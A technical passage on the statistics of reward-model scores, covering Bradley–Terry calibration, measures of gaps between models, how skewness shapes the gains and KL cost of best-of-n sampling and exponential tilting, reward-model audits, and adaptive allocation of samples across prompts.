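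This reply assumes that annotators' choices fit the model. Suppose they prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and answer 2 to answer 3, each in 73% of comparisons. Each figure corresponds to a lead of 1 point, so answer 1 must lead answer 3 by 2 points and win 88% of the time. If it wins only 73%, no set of scores fits all three figures. In general, the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons (*Attention Limited Reward Learning*, 2026). When they don't, training produces compromise scores that can reverse the order annotators would choose after careful thought.

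Bradley–Terry scores can fit annotators' preferences perfectly without measuring quality. As the same paper points out, they can exactly represent a consistent preference for a familiar format.

The relative size of score gaps also depends on the curve that links scores to choice probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a broader family by making specific assumptions about how rewards are distributed. Other assumptions would give a different scale. For example, the choice probabilities that correspond to leads of 10 points and 1 point under Bradley–Terry would correspond to leads that differ by a factor of only about 6.4 under a Gaussian curve. The scores of failed answers are therefore especially sensitive to the choice of curve.

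Comparisons also provide little information about how low a failure should score. An answer that trails by 10 points should win about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one that trails by 20 points about once in 485 million. Ten thousand comparisons would rarely distinguish between the two, yet scoring A's failures at −20 instead of −10 would double the mean gap to 1.

The reward model must also have learned the right probabilities, not only the right order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the correct order is enough for picking the best answer, while Bradley–Terry training also aims for calibrated probabilities, which may be harder to learn. A reward model can therefore select good answers even if its score differences don't match annotators' odds.

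Finally, a developer may want to know how often annotators would prefer E's answers to D's, rather than the average log-odds. Since D always scores 0, the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator prefers E's answer is the sigmoid of E's score. If the model fits perfectly, annotators will choose E's answers 52.6% of the time, even though D has the higher mean reward.

### Alternatives to the mean gap

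The table compares B with A, which has rare failures, and with C, whose answers are all slightly worse. Positive gaps favour B.

| Measure | B against A | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median gap | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Gap at the 1st percentile | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| Gap at the 90th percentile | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Probability that B wins | 52.5% | 64% |
| Gap under best-of-16 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

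The median gap compares typical answers. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* recommends the median because an increasing rescaling can't change which group's median is higher. Such a rescaling can still change the size of the gap. The median gap also barely reflects A's failures, which would be a serious omission if a failure meant something like dangerous medical advice.

Gaps at several percentiles, or quantile gaps, show where two distributions differ. Their average over all percentiles is the mean gap. For A and B, the lowest 5% contribute about 0.40 to the mean gap of 0.5. Quantile gaps don't give a single overall result, so when they change sign between quantiles, the conclusion depends on which quantiles one looks at. *Distributional Difference-in-Differences Models with Multiple Time Periods* (2024) describes this problem in policy evaluation. Estimating extreme percentiles also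 requires many answers.

The probability of winning depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. However, it doesn't measure how much better the winner is. B would beat A 52.5% of the time whether the failures scored −10 or −1,000. Probabilities of winning can also form a cycle, where one model usually beats a second, the second usually beats a third, and the third usually beats the first. The models then can't be ranked by these probabilities.

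The percentile within the prompt applies the same idea to a single answer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* replaces each reward with the probability that a new answer from the same model would score lower. If rewards are continuous, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, however skewed the raw scores. An answer that scores 2 has nearly the same percentile under A's distribution as under B's, but its z-scores under the two distributions are not close.

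Percentiles discard the distances between scores. Like centring, they also discard the prompt's overall level, so they could cause similar losses in selection across prompts. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* notes that when rewards are already comparable between prompts, as with correct and incorrect answers in mathematics, percentiles optimise relative performance on each prompt instead of average accuracy. Pass/fail rewards also have many ties, so their percentiles can't be evenly spread.

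If a developer will use best-of-n, the most direct measure is the gap between the two models' average best-of-n rewards at the chosen n. At n = 1 this is the mean gap, and for larger n it can have the opposite sign. Suppose model A's rewards are Gaussian with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 1.2, and model B's are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A trails B by 0.2 on single answers but is more likely to produce scores above 1. A formula in *Point and interval estimators of a changepoint in stochastical dominance* (2025) gives this threshold. A overtakes B at n = 4 and leads by 0.15 at n = 16.

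A gap measured at n = 16 may not hold at n = 4 or n = 256, so developers must know in advance which n they will use. The gap is still an average of rewards, so rescaling them can change it even though best-of-n picks the same answers. And if the reward model overrates the highest-scoring answers, the gap in true quality may be quite different.

A developer who cares most about failures could instead give low scores extra weight. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, used the entropic value,

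V = −(1/β) log E[exp(−β × reward)],

in which a larger β puts more weight on the worst outcomes. They applied it to disagreement between people rating the same answer, but the formula works equally well for rewards across answers. The gap between B and A is 0.82 at β = 0.1 and 6.5 at β = 1, so the choice of β matters a great deal.

Zou and colleagues also considered a simpler rule, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With skewed rewards, it would penalise unusually good answers as well as unusually bad ones, so it would give the same value to the two mirror-image sets of ten scores in the first section.

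### How audits of reward models standardise effects

Researchers who audit reward models look for changes to a prompt or answer that shift the scores but shouldn't. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change, including typing errors, irrelevant web links, synonyms and translation into another language. For each pair of answers, it computed the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins, before and after the change. It divided the average drop in this probability by the standard deviation of the drops, which gives a paired version of Cohen's d.

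Using probabilities instead of raw rewards limits the influence of extreme scores because no drop can exceed 1. It also puts reward models with different units on a common scale, although a model with widely spaced scores will have probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

Dividing the mean drop in probability by the standard deviation of the drops makes the result hard to interpret when the drops are skewed. Suppose a change lowers the probability by the same amount in 5% of pairs and has no effect on the rest. The paired d is then √(0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.23, whether that amount is 0.8 or 0.08. If another change lowers the probabilities across all pairs by an average of about 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01, its d is about 1. This is roughly four times as large, although the second change would almost never affect which answer wins.

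*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that answer surveys in place of people. The researchers changed one detail of an imagined respondent, such as gender, and measured how the answers shifted. A model that shifts every respondent's answers by the same small amount gets a large paired d, so they also divided the average shift by the standard deviation of 263 real people's answers, which doesn't shrink when the shifts are uniform. An audit of reward models could likewise divide by the spread of rewards for ordinary answers to the same prompt, though a few failures would inflate that spread too.

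Skewness can also affect the significance test in *Reward Auditor*. The test flips the signs of the drops at random and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. It assumes that, if the change has no average effect, a drop of a given size is as likely as an equal rise. A change that causes a few large drops and many tiny rises violates this assumption. The error is small with many pairs, but with few pairs the test will tend to miss such changes.

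The audit's results seem to have some practical value. Zang and colleagues used ten of the reward models to train language models, with and without these kinds of change in the training data. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the worse the language model trained with the changes did compared with the one trained without them (rank correlation −0.88). However, they had deliberately chosen five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

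Some audits avoid standardising. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, length or tone, then measures how much the reward gap between it and the rejected answer changes, in the reward model's own units, and whether the preference flips. The size of the change is useful for comparisons within one reward model, but not between reward models with different scales.

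Flips are easier to interpret because they depend only on the order of the scores. In an audit of how reward models score code, *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) reports a formatting effect of 1.24 for one model, against a margin of 0.04 for the quality the model was supposed to measure. The consequence is clearer from how often the model preferred a buggy program with comments to a terse correct one, which was 98.6% of the time. However, a count of flips would miss a lead that shrinks from 3 points to 0.1, even though a slightly stronger change might then reverse it.

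## Calculating what best-of-n and exponential tilting gain from a skewed distribution

Best-of-n and exponential tilting both favour high scores, so the average reward they add depends on the whole shape of the reward distribution, not only on its mean and standard deviation. Comparing three distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 shows how much skewness matters. The first is normal. The second is E − 1, where E follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. It has a skewness of 2, a long upper tail and no scores below −1. The third is its mirror image, 1 − E, with a skewness of −2, a long lower tail and no scores above 1. The second and third are much more skewed than the reward distributions that Aouad and colleagues measured for their four prompts, which makes the effects easier to see.

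The gain is the average reward after selection minus the average reward of the reference policy. The calculations concern only the scores, not whether the highest-scoring answers are truly the best.

### The average reward of the best of n answers

Let Q(u) be the score at percentile u, so that a share u of answers score below Q(u). Sampling a random answer is equivalent to drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and looking up Q(u). The best of n answers is the one with the highest u. All n values of u are below a level v with probability vⁿ, so the highest has density n·u^(n−1), and

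expected best-of-n reward = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

At n = 1 every percentile has equal weight, and the integral is the mean. As n grows, more of the weight moves to the top percentiles, so the highest-scoring 10% of answers have 34% of the weight at n = 4 and 81% at n = 16. *Whether or Where?* uses the same integral for true quality, replacing Q(u) with the average true quality of answers whose scores are at percentile u.

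For the right-skewed distribution, Q(u) = −1 − log(1 − u), and the integral equals 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For the left-skewed distribution, Q(u) = 1 + log u, and the integral equals 1 − 1/n. The values for the normal distribution come from numerical integration.

| n | Normal | Right-skewed | Left-skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
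| 16 | 1.77 | 2.38 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.74 | 0.98 |

At n = 16, best-of-n gains about two and a half times as much from the right-skewed distribution as from the left-skewed one. Increasing n from 16 to 64 adds 1.36 to the right-skewed gain but only 0.05 to the left-skewed gain, which cannot exceed 1.

The differences are smaller at the skewness of real prompts, which ranged from −0.75 to −0.22 in the measurements by Aouad and colleagues. For flipped gamma distributions, best-of-16 gains roughly 1.68 standard deviations at a skewness of −0.22 (5% less than for a normal distribution) and 1.45 at −0.75 (18% less). For a gamma distribution with a skewness of +0.75, it gains about 2.05.

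### The direction of skew first matters at n = 3

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them, so the expected gain from best-of-2 is half the average gap between the scores of two random answers. Flipping a distribution leaves every gap the same size, so a distribution and its mirror image have the same best-of-2 gain. The two skewed distributions are mirror images with an average gap of 1, so both gain 0.50. The normal distribution gains more because its average gap is 1.13.

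L-moments extend this calculation to larger n. The first, λ₁, is the mean reward. The second, λ₂, is half the average gap between the rewards of two sampled answers. The third, λ₃, is one third of the average of (highest − 2 × middle + lowest) among the rewards of three. The L-skewness from the first section is λ₃/λ₂.

Let a, b and c be the average lowest, middle and highest of three scores. They add up to 3λ₁. The three possible pairs have gaps that average 2(c − a)/3, so c − a = 3λ₂. By definition, a − 2b + c = 3λ₃. Solving these three equations for c gives

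E[best of 3] = λ₁ + 3λ₂/2 + λ₃/2.

Both skewed distributions have λ₂ = 1/2, but λ₃ is 1/6 for the right-skewed one and −1/6 for the left-skewed one. The formula gives 0.75 + 0.083 = 0.83 and 0.75 − 0.083 = 0.67, as in the table.

For larger n, the coefficient of λ₂ is 3(n − 1)/(n + 1) and that of λ₃ is 5(n − 1)(n − 2)/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The λ₃ coefficient is zero at n = 2, 0.5 at n = 3 and 3.43 at n = 16, where the λ₂ coefficient is 2.65. Asymmetry therefore matters more as n grows. Higher L-moments also contribute, starting with λ₄ at n = 4.

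L-moments are one kind of L-statistic, a weighted sum of sorted scores. In *OrderGrad*, Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed how to train a model to maximise any L-statistic of its rewards. They express the average value of the j-th lowest of k scores as a weighted integral of Q(u), with the weights centred on u = j/(k + 1). Best-of-k is the case j = k.

They also estimate these averages from a pool of N scored answers by averaging the highest score over every possible subset of n answers, instead of simulating best-of-n. This requires sorting the scores only once, because the m-th lowest score in the pool is the highest in C(m − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

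The two mirror-image sets of ten scores in the first section illustrate this. In both sets, the best of two scores averages 2.11 over all pairs. The best of three averages 2.47 over all triples in the negatively skewed set and 2.87 in the positively skewed one.

### A model with a lower mean can win

Suppose one model has the right-skewed reward distribution with every score lowered by 0.2, and another has the left-skewed distribution. The right-skewed model's expected reward is 0.2 lower on single answers. Under best-of-n, it is still lower at n = 3 (0.63 versus 0.67) but higher at n = 4 (0.88 versus 0.75). Compared with a model with normal rewards, the right-skewed model first has the higher expected reward at n = 7 (1.39 versus 1.35).

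Reversals like this occur in practice. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) compared the image generator SD3.5-M with versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. They generated 128 images for each of 800 prompts from GenEval2, a benchmark of scenes with several required elements, such as two flamingos and five pink rabbits, and calculated each model's average best-of-n score. The table shows the results for the original model and a version trained with FlowGRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generation.

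| n | Original model | After FlowGRPO training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 |

On GenEval2, training improved the typical image but made the best images slightly worse. Wang and Ying confirmed this by subtracting the original model's score from the trained model's at each percentile and averaging over prompts, which gave a negative difference near the top. The trained models kept their lead on two other tests. Their lead shrank as n grew on a test of rendering text and hardly changed on a test of general appeal.

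These results support the percentile calculation, but they don't show that skewness caused the reversal. Wang and Ying did not report skewness, and a smaller spread after training could have the same effect, as with the two Gaussian models in the previous section.

### What exponential tilting gains

The gain from tilting follows from the cumulant generating function,

K(β) = log E[exp(β × reward)],

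where the average is over answers from the reference policy. In this notation, tilting multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by exp(βr − K(β)). The average reward after tilting is the derivative K′(β). The KL divergence is the average of βr − K(β) over the tilted answers, which is βK′(β) − K(β).

If the reference rewards have mean μ, standard deviation σ and skewness γ, then for small β

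K(β) = μβ + β²σ²/2 + β³γσ³/6 + …

and therefore

mean = μ + βσ² + β²γσ³/2 + …

KL = β²σ²/2 + β³γσ³/3 + …

Positive skewness increases both the gain and the KL at a given β. To see whether it helps at a fixed KL of D nats, we can solve the last equation for β, which gives βσ ≈ √(2D) − 2γD/3, and substitute this into the mean:

gain ≈ σ(√(2D) + γD/3).

Positive skewness still helps, but less than a comparison at equal β suggests. We can check the approximation against the exact formulas for the three example distributions.

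| | Normal | Right-skewed | Left-skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at strength β | β | β/(1 − β) | β/(1 + β) |
| Gain at β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| KL at β = 0.5, in nats | 0.125 | 0.307 | 0.072 |
| Gain at a KL of 0.125 nats | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| The same, by the approximation | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

At β = 0.5, the right-skewed distribution gains three times as much as the left-skewed one, but it uses more than four times as much KL. At an equal KL of 0.125 nats, it gains only about 40% more. For a real prompt with a skewness of −0.75, the approximation predicts a gain 6% below the normal one at this KL. At 2 nats, the approximation is already poor for the left-skewed example, giving 0.67 when the true gain is 0.95.

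As β approaches 1, the right-skewed gain β/(1 − β) grows without limit. At β = 1, the weight exp(r) exactly cancels the exp(−r) decay of the upper tail, so the average of exp(β × reward) is infinite and the tilted distribution does not exist.

Tilting a finite pool of answers never gives an infinite result. Aouad and colleagues approximate tilting by weighting each of a prompt's 8,192 sampled answers in proportion to exp(β × reward). The tilted average reward can't exceed the best score in the pool, which for right-skewed rewards would be about 8.6 on average. Near β = 1, the result would depend heavily on the few best answers that happened to be in the pool.

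### A ceiling on the gain at a given KL

Tilting has the highest average reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy. To see why, take any policy π and a tilted policy of strength t. The KL divergence of π from the tilted policy is

KL(π) − t × (average reward under π) + K(t),

where KL(π) is its divergence from the reference policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so

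average reward under π ≤ (KL(π) + K(t))/t for every t > 0.

The tilted policy of strength t reaches this limit exactly, so no other policy with the same KL can do better.

For Gaussian rewards, K(t) = μt + σ²t²/2, and the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2. The lowest value of this expression, at t = √(2·KL)/σ, gives

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL).

At 2 nats, a policy can therefore gain at most 2 standard deviations on a prompt with Gaussian rewards. Aouad and colleagues use this bound in the theory behind their scaling law. The bound has the same square-root form as the early gains researchers have measured.

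The argument also works for non-Gaussian rewards with sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that for some number s, K(t) − μt is at most s²t²/2 for every t. The bound is then s√(2·KL), which has the same square-root form, but s can be much larger than the standard deviation.

If 1% of answers pass under a pass/fail reward, the reward's standard deviation is about 0.10. Always giving a correct answer would gain 0.99, with a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Using the standard deviation as s in the Gaussian bound would wrongly limit the gain to 0.30. The bound holds for any reward between 0 and 1 when s = 1/2, but here that gives a limit of 1.52, which is useless because the gain can't exceed 0.99.

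Only the upper tail matters for this ceiling, because the proof uses only positive t. The left-skewed distribution satisfies the bound with s = 1 despite its long lower tail, but no value of s works for the right-skewed one. At a KL of 2 nats, the right-skewed distribution gains 3.5 standard deviations, well above the Gaussian limit of 2, and at high KL its gain grows almost in proportion to KL instead of √KL.

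### The KL cost of best-of-n

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u over selected answers is −1/n. Therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula doesn't depend on the score distribution. Without ties, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats on every prompt, whether the rewards are normal or skewed. The selected answer's average percentile is also the same for every prompt, at n/(n + 1), or 94% for n = 16.

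The table compares the gains from best-of-n with those from tilting at the same KL.

| n | KL, in nats | Normal: best-of-n / tilting | Right-skewed: best-of-n / tilting | Left-skewed: best-of-n / tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 / 1.13 | 1.08 / 1.59 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 / 1.92 | 2.38 / 3.29 | 0.94 / 0.94 |

For the left-skewed distribution, the two methods are identical. The share u of answers scoring below r is exp(r − 1), so the factor n·u^(n−1) is proportional to exp((n − 1)r), which is exponential tilting with β = n − 1. For the right-skewed distribution, best-of-16 gains 28% less than tilting because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most 16, while tilting's multiplier keeps growing with the score.

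Best-of-n and tilting can produce different reward distributions even when their KL is equal and their average rewards are similar. For Gaussian rewards, Faria and Smith point out that the variance of the best-of-n reward shrinks as n grows, while tilting leaves the variance unchanged. Tilting normal rewards to match best-of-16's average gain of 1.77 standard deviations requires a KL of only 1.56 nats. But about 3.9% of the tilted answers score below the reference policy's mean, compared with one in 65,536 under best-of-16. A developer who worries about occasional bad answers might therefore prefer best-of-n despite its higher KL.

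Ties lower the KL of best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier work treated log n − (n − 1)/n as exact, although it is only an upper bound. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) argues that the difference is negligible because each possible answer has a very low probability. This is reasonable when different answers have different scores, but not for pass/fail rewards. With ties broken at random, the KL of best-of-16 is 1.42 nats on a prompt with 10% correct answers and only 0.11 nats on one with 90%. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* proves that ties also lower the average percentile of the winner.

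### Ranks, distances and the budget for each prompt

A transformation that preserves the order of the scores can turn any of the three example distributions into either of the others. Best-of-n depends only on that order, so it would choose the same answers from a given pool under all three. The gains of 1.77, 2.38 and 0.94 at n = 16 would then measure the same selection on different scales.

Tilting would favour different answers on each reward scale. Even doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. More extreme transformations can make tilting impossible. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the absolute value of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, to create heavy tails without changing the ranking. If the original rewards are Gaussian, the average of exp(β × reward)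 after this transformation is infinite for every β above zero.

A fixed β also gives different KL divergences on different prompts. Doubling the standard deviation of Gaussian rewards quadruples the KL. Skewness changes the KL even when the standard deviations are equal. To reach a KL of 0.125 nats, β must be 0.50 for the normal distribution, 0.37 for the right-skewed one and 0.73 for the left-skewed one.

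Using the same β for every prompt gives the highest average reward if the limit applies to the average KL over all prompts, as in Aouad and colleagues' formulation, because it uses more KL where the gain is larger. Suppose half the prompts have right-skewed rewards and half have left-skewed ones. Tilting with β = 0.5 gives an average gain of 0.67 at an average KL of 0.19 nats, while a KL of 0.19 nats on every prompt would give an average gain of only 0.62. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the divergence on each prompt separately, so each prompt needs its own β.

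The argument for a common β holds only if one point of reward is worth the same on every prompt. If scores for some prompts are more spread out for reasons unrelated to quality, tilting will produce too much KL divergence on those prompts. Best-of-n avoids this problem but can't take advantage of real differences between prompts.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n combines the two methods. It samples n answers, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ), where λ is a temperature. It becomes ordinary best-of-n as λ approaches zero, and the reference policy as λ approaches infinity. If λ stays fixed and n increases, it approaches exponential tilting with β = 1/λ.

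According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the KL divergence of the ideal tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most

log(1 + CV²/n),

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(β × reward) divided by its mean. At β = 0.5, CV² is 0.28 for normal rewards and 0.125 for left-skewed ones. To guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats, 29 answers are enough in the normal case and 13 in the left-skewed case. For right-skewed rewards, CV² is already infinite at β = 0.5, because it involves the average of exp(2β × reward). Soft best-of-n still approaches tilting in that case, but the bound gives no indication of how many answers it needs.

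If all rewards are between 0 and 1, CV can't be infinite, and the paper gives a simpler rule that guarantees a divergence of at most ε if λ is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε). With 16 answers and ε = 0.1, the rule requires λ to be at least 0.5, so β can be at most 2.

The paper's example has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-n falls clearly short of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL until n reaches about 50, while soft best-of-n comes close to it. The rewards have a skewness of about 3.5, and best-of-n should do poorly on right-skewed distributions like this. With left-skewed rewards, there may be little or nothing to improve.

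Unlike ideal tilting, soft best-of-n still works however long the upper tail is. It can choose only from the n sampled answers, so it can't multiply any answer's probability by more than n, and its KL can't exceed log n.

### Best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate

Gui and colleagues compared policies by win rate, which is the probability that an answer from the new policy scores at least as high as an answer from the reference policy. They argue that preference data determines only the order of the answers, so average reward is not a meaningful target. (The Bradley–Terry model does fix the distances between scores, but only if its assumptions hold.)

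An answer at percentile u beats a random reference answer with probability u, so a policy's win rate is the average percentile of its answers. Maximising the win rate under a KL limit is the same problem as before, with the percentile in place of the reward. The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(c·u), where the constant c depends on the KL limit.

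At the KL of best-of-2, 0.19 nats, this policy has a win rate of 67.6%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. At the KL of best-of-4, the win rates are 80.4% and 80.0%, and at the KL of best-of-16, both are 94.1%. The win rate of best-of-n is therefore always close to optimal for its KL.

This result depends only on percentiles, so it holds for every continuous reward distribution, however skewed. It is consistent with the 28% shortfall for right-skewed rewards because best-of-16 and tilting with the same KL differ in how much weight they give to the highest scores, which strongly affects the average reward but barely affects the win rate. Whether best-of-n is good enough therefore depends on how much more an exceptional answer is worth than a good one.

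### Skewness does not determine the gain at large n

Two distributions with the same mean, standard deviation and skewness can have very different best-of-n gains. Suppose a score is 1 + √2 (about 2.41) with probability 14.6% and 1 − √2 (about −0.41) otherwise. This distribution has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and skewness 2, like the right-skewed exponential. At n = 16, the two-valued distribution gains 2.19 and the exponential gains 2.38. The gains are 2.41 and 3.74 at n = 64, and 2.41 and 6.51 at n = 1,024. By n = 100, even the normal distribution, which has no skewness, gains more than the two-valued one.

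A distribution with more negative skewness can also have a larger gain. Model A in the previous section had Gaussian scores except for 5% failures, which gave it a skewness of about −3.0. At n = 64 its gain is about 1.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.98 for the left-skewed exponential, which has a skewness of −2. Model A gains more because its upper tail is Gaussian, whereas the exponential has a ceiling. This matters for real prompts, where a minority of bad answers may cause much of the negative skewness.

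At large n, the gain from best-of-n depends on how quickly the upper tail shrinks. Zhang and colleagues describe tails with a number θ, where the probability of a score above t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). A Gaussian has θ = 2, an exponential has θ = 1, and values below 1 mean tails heavier than the exponential's. The expected highest score among n answers grows like (log n)^(1/θ), which is √(log n) for Gaussian rewards, log n for the right-skewed exponential, and (log n)² for θ = 1/2.

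If rewards are a mixture of Gaussian groups, the group with the largest standard deviation dominates the extreme upper tail. Faria and Smith use this to calculate the tilting strength β that corresponds to a given n. They ignore all but the widest group, replace n with the expected number of answers from that group, and choose β so that the most likely reward is the same under best-of-n and tilting. For a single normal distribution with n = 16, their formula gives β of about 1.6.

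The group with the widest spread of rewards may not matter at the values of n that developers use. In an earlier example, half the answers were correct, with mean reward 2 and standard deviation 1, and half were incorrect, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The incorrect group is wider, but it supplies most of the answers above a threshold only when the threshold exceeds 6. A reward of 6 is four standard deviations above each group's mean, and only about one answer in 32,000 scores that high. At n = 64, most of the top-scoring answers are still correct.

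When θ is below 1, a limit on KL no longer limits the gain. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is exp(−√t), so θ = 1/2. A new policy picks an answer with a reward above 10,000 once in 1,000 times and otherwise follows the reference policy. Such answers have probability exp(−100) under the reference policy, so the KL is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 nats, but the average reward rises by about 10. If the policy instead picks an answer with a reward above 1,000,000 once in 10,000 times, the KL is still at most 0.1 nats, but the average rises by about 100. A policy can gain any amount at the same KL by going further into the tail.

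Best-of-n can't do this, because it multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. With the same rewards, best-of-16 gains about 11. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalises very large increases in probability more heavily.

It is unclear how often this matters for real reward models. Zhang and colleagues say that the scores of common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers had to create heavy tails artificially. Sampling would also never, in practice, produce an answer with a probability of exp(−100), about one in 10⁴³. A policy would have to reach such answers another way, such as by being trained directly against the reward model.

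## Experiments that select from real pools of answers

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the reward distribution is known. Developers have to estimate it from scored answers, which uses part of the sampling budget. Several studies have estimated the distribution from real answers to decide which prompts should get more samples or when to stop sampling.

### Moving samples between prompts

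The March 2026 revision of *AdaBoN* divides a fixed number of samples among a batch of prompts to maximize the sum of each prompt's best reward. In the main experiments, each batch had five prompts and 600 samples, an average of 120 per prompt.

The method first uses 75% of the budget for exploration, generating and scoring 90 answers to each prompt. It then estimates each prompt's reward distribution by kernel density estimation, which replaces every observed score with a small Gaussian bump and averages the bumps. With 90 scores, each bump has a standard deviation about 0.41 times that of the scores. The method simulates draws from this estimate to calculate how much additional answers would raise the best reward so far. It assigns the remaining 150 samples one at a time, each to the prompt where the expected maximum would rise most. If the estimates are right, this greedy rule gives the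 best division, because each extra answer to a prompt raises the expected maximum by no more than the one before.

A simple example from the paper has two prompts with pass/fail rewards, success rates of 95% and 5%, and 50 samples in total. Equal allocation gives an expected total reward of 1.72. Sampling ten answers to each prompt, then giving the other 30 samples to whichever prompt has no success yet, raises this to 1.87. Both prompts have a reward standard deviation of 0.22, but the skewness is −4.13 for the first and +4.13 for the second. Nearly all the gain comes from moving samples to the positively skewed prompt.

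The experiments tested the method on 12 pairs of models, each combining a language model (Mistral, Qwen, Gemma or Llama) with a reward model (RM-Mistral, FsfairX or ArmoRM). The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concern helpfulness and safety. Each dataset supplied 50 batches. The win rate is how often the method's total reward beat that of equal allocation, counting ties as half, so 0.50 means no advantage.

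On AlpacaEval, the median win rate was between 0.54 and 0.62 for every pair. It rose with the number of prompts in a batch, reaching 0.74 for Qwen and RM-Mistral with 20 prompts.

These win rates don't show how large the advantage was. The researchers also reported that the method was competitive with equal allocations that had 20% more samples. They based this on a score that adds up the method's probabilities of at least matching equal allocation with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 240 samples per prompt. The median scores were around 150. But for a single prompt, equal allocation with 120 samples would score about 132 against itself, so part of the method's apparent advantage comes from how the score is calculated.

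### Lower win rates with left-skewed rewards

The method's advantage was smallest when ArmoRM scored Qwen's answers. The table shows the median win rates for Qwen.

| Prompts | RM-Mistral | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

In the earlier skewness histograms, Qwen with ArmoRM was the pairing whose rewards were left-skewed on the vast majority of AlpacaEval prompts. The researchers concluded that equal allocation is already close to optimal for such prompts.

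A calculation with the exponential examples from the previous section supports this explanation. Suppose all prompts have the left-skewed shape but different standard deviations s. After n samples, the expected maximum is s/n below the ceiling, and the total shortfall is smallest when each prompt gets samples in proportion to √s. With the right-skewed shape, the expected maximum grows roughly like s·log n, and the best allocation is in proportion to s. A prompt with four times the standard deviation of another should get twice as many samples if the rewards are left-skewed and four times as many if they are right-skewed, so equal allocation is closer to optimal in the left-skewed case.

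The experimental evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing histograms for different reward models, which may differ in other ways. On HH-RLHF, where most of the Qwen–ArmoRM distributions were also left-skewed, the win rate was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than with the other reward models. On AlpacaEval, the Qwen–ArmoRM win rate rose to 0.63 with 20 prompts per batch, so equal allocation was still somewhat short of optimal.

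A more direct test would use an increasing transformation to remove the left skew from ArmoRM's scores, then rerun the method on the same answers. If the win rate rose, the other differences between reward models could not be the cause.

### Allocating samples by standard deviation

A simpler method is to give more samples to prompts with more variable rewards. The researchers tested this with a control called VarBoN, which also starts with 90 samples per prompt but divides the remaining samples in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. On AlpacaEval, its median win rate against equal allocation was between 0.48 and 0.50 for all 12 pairs of models, so it did no better than giving every prompt the same number of samples.

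The standard deviation is a poor predictor of the gain from extra samples. The normal, right-skewed and left-skewed distributions in the previous section all have a standard deviation of 1. Increasing n from 100 to 200 raises the expected maximum by 0.24 for the normal distribution, 0.69 for the right-skewed one and only 0.005 for the left-skewed one. VarBoN would give all three the same number of extra samples.

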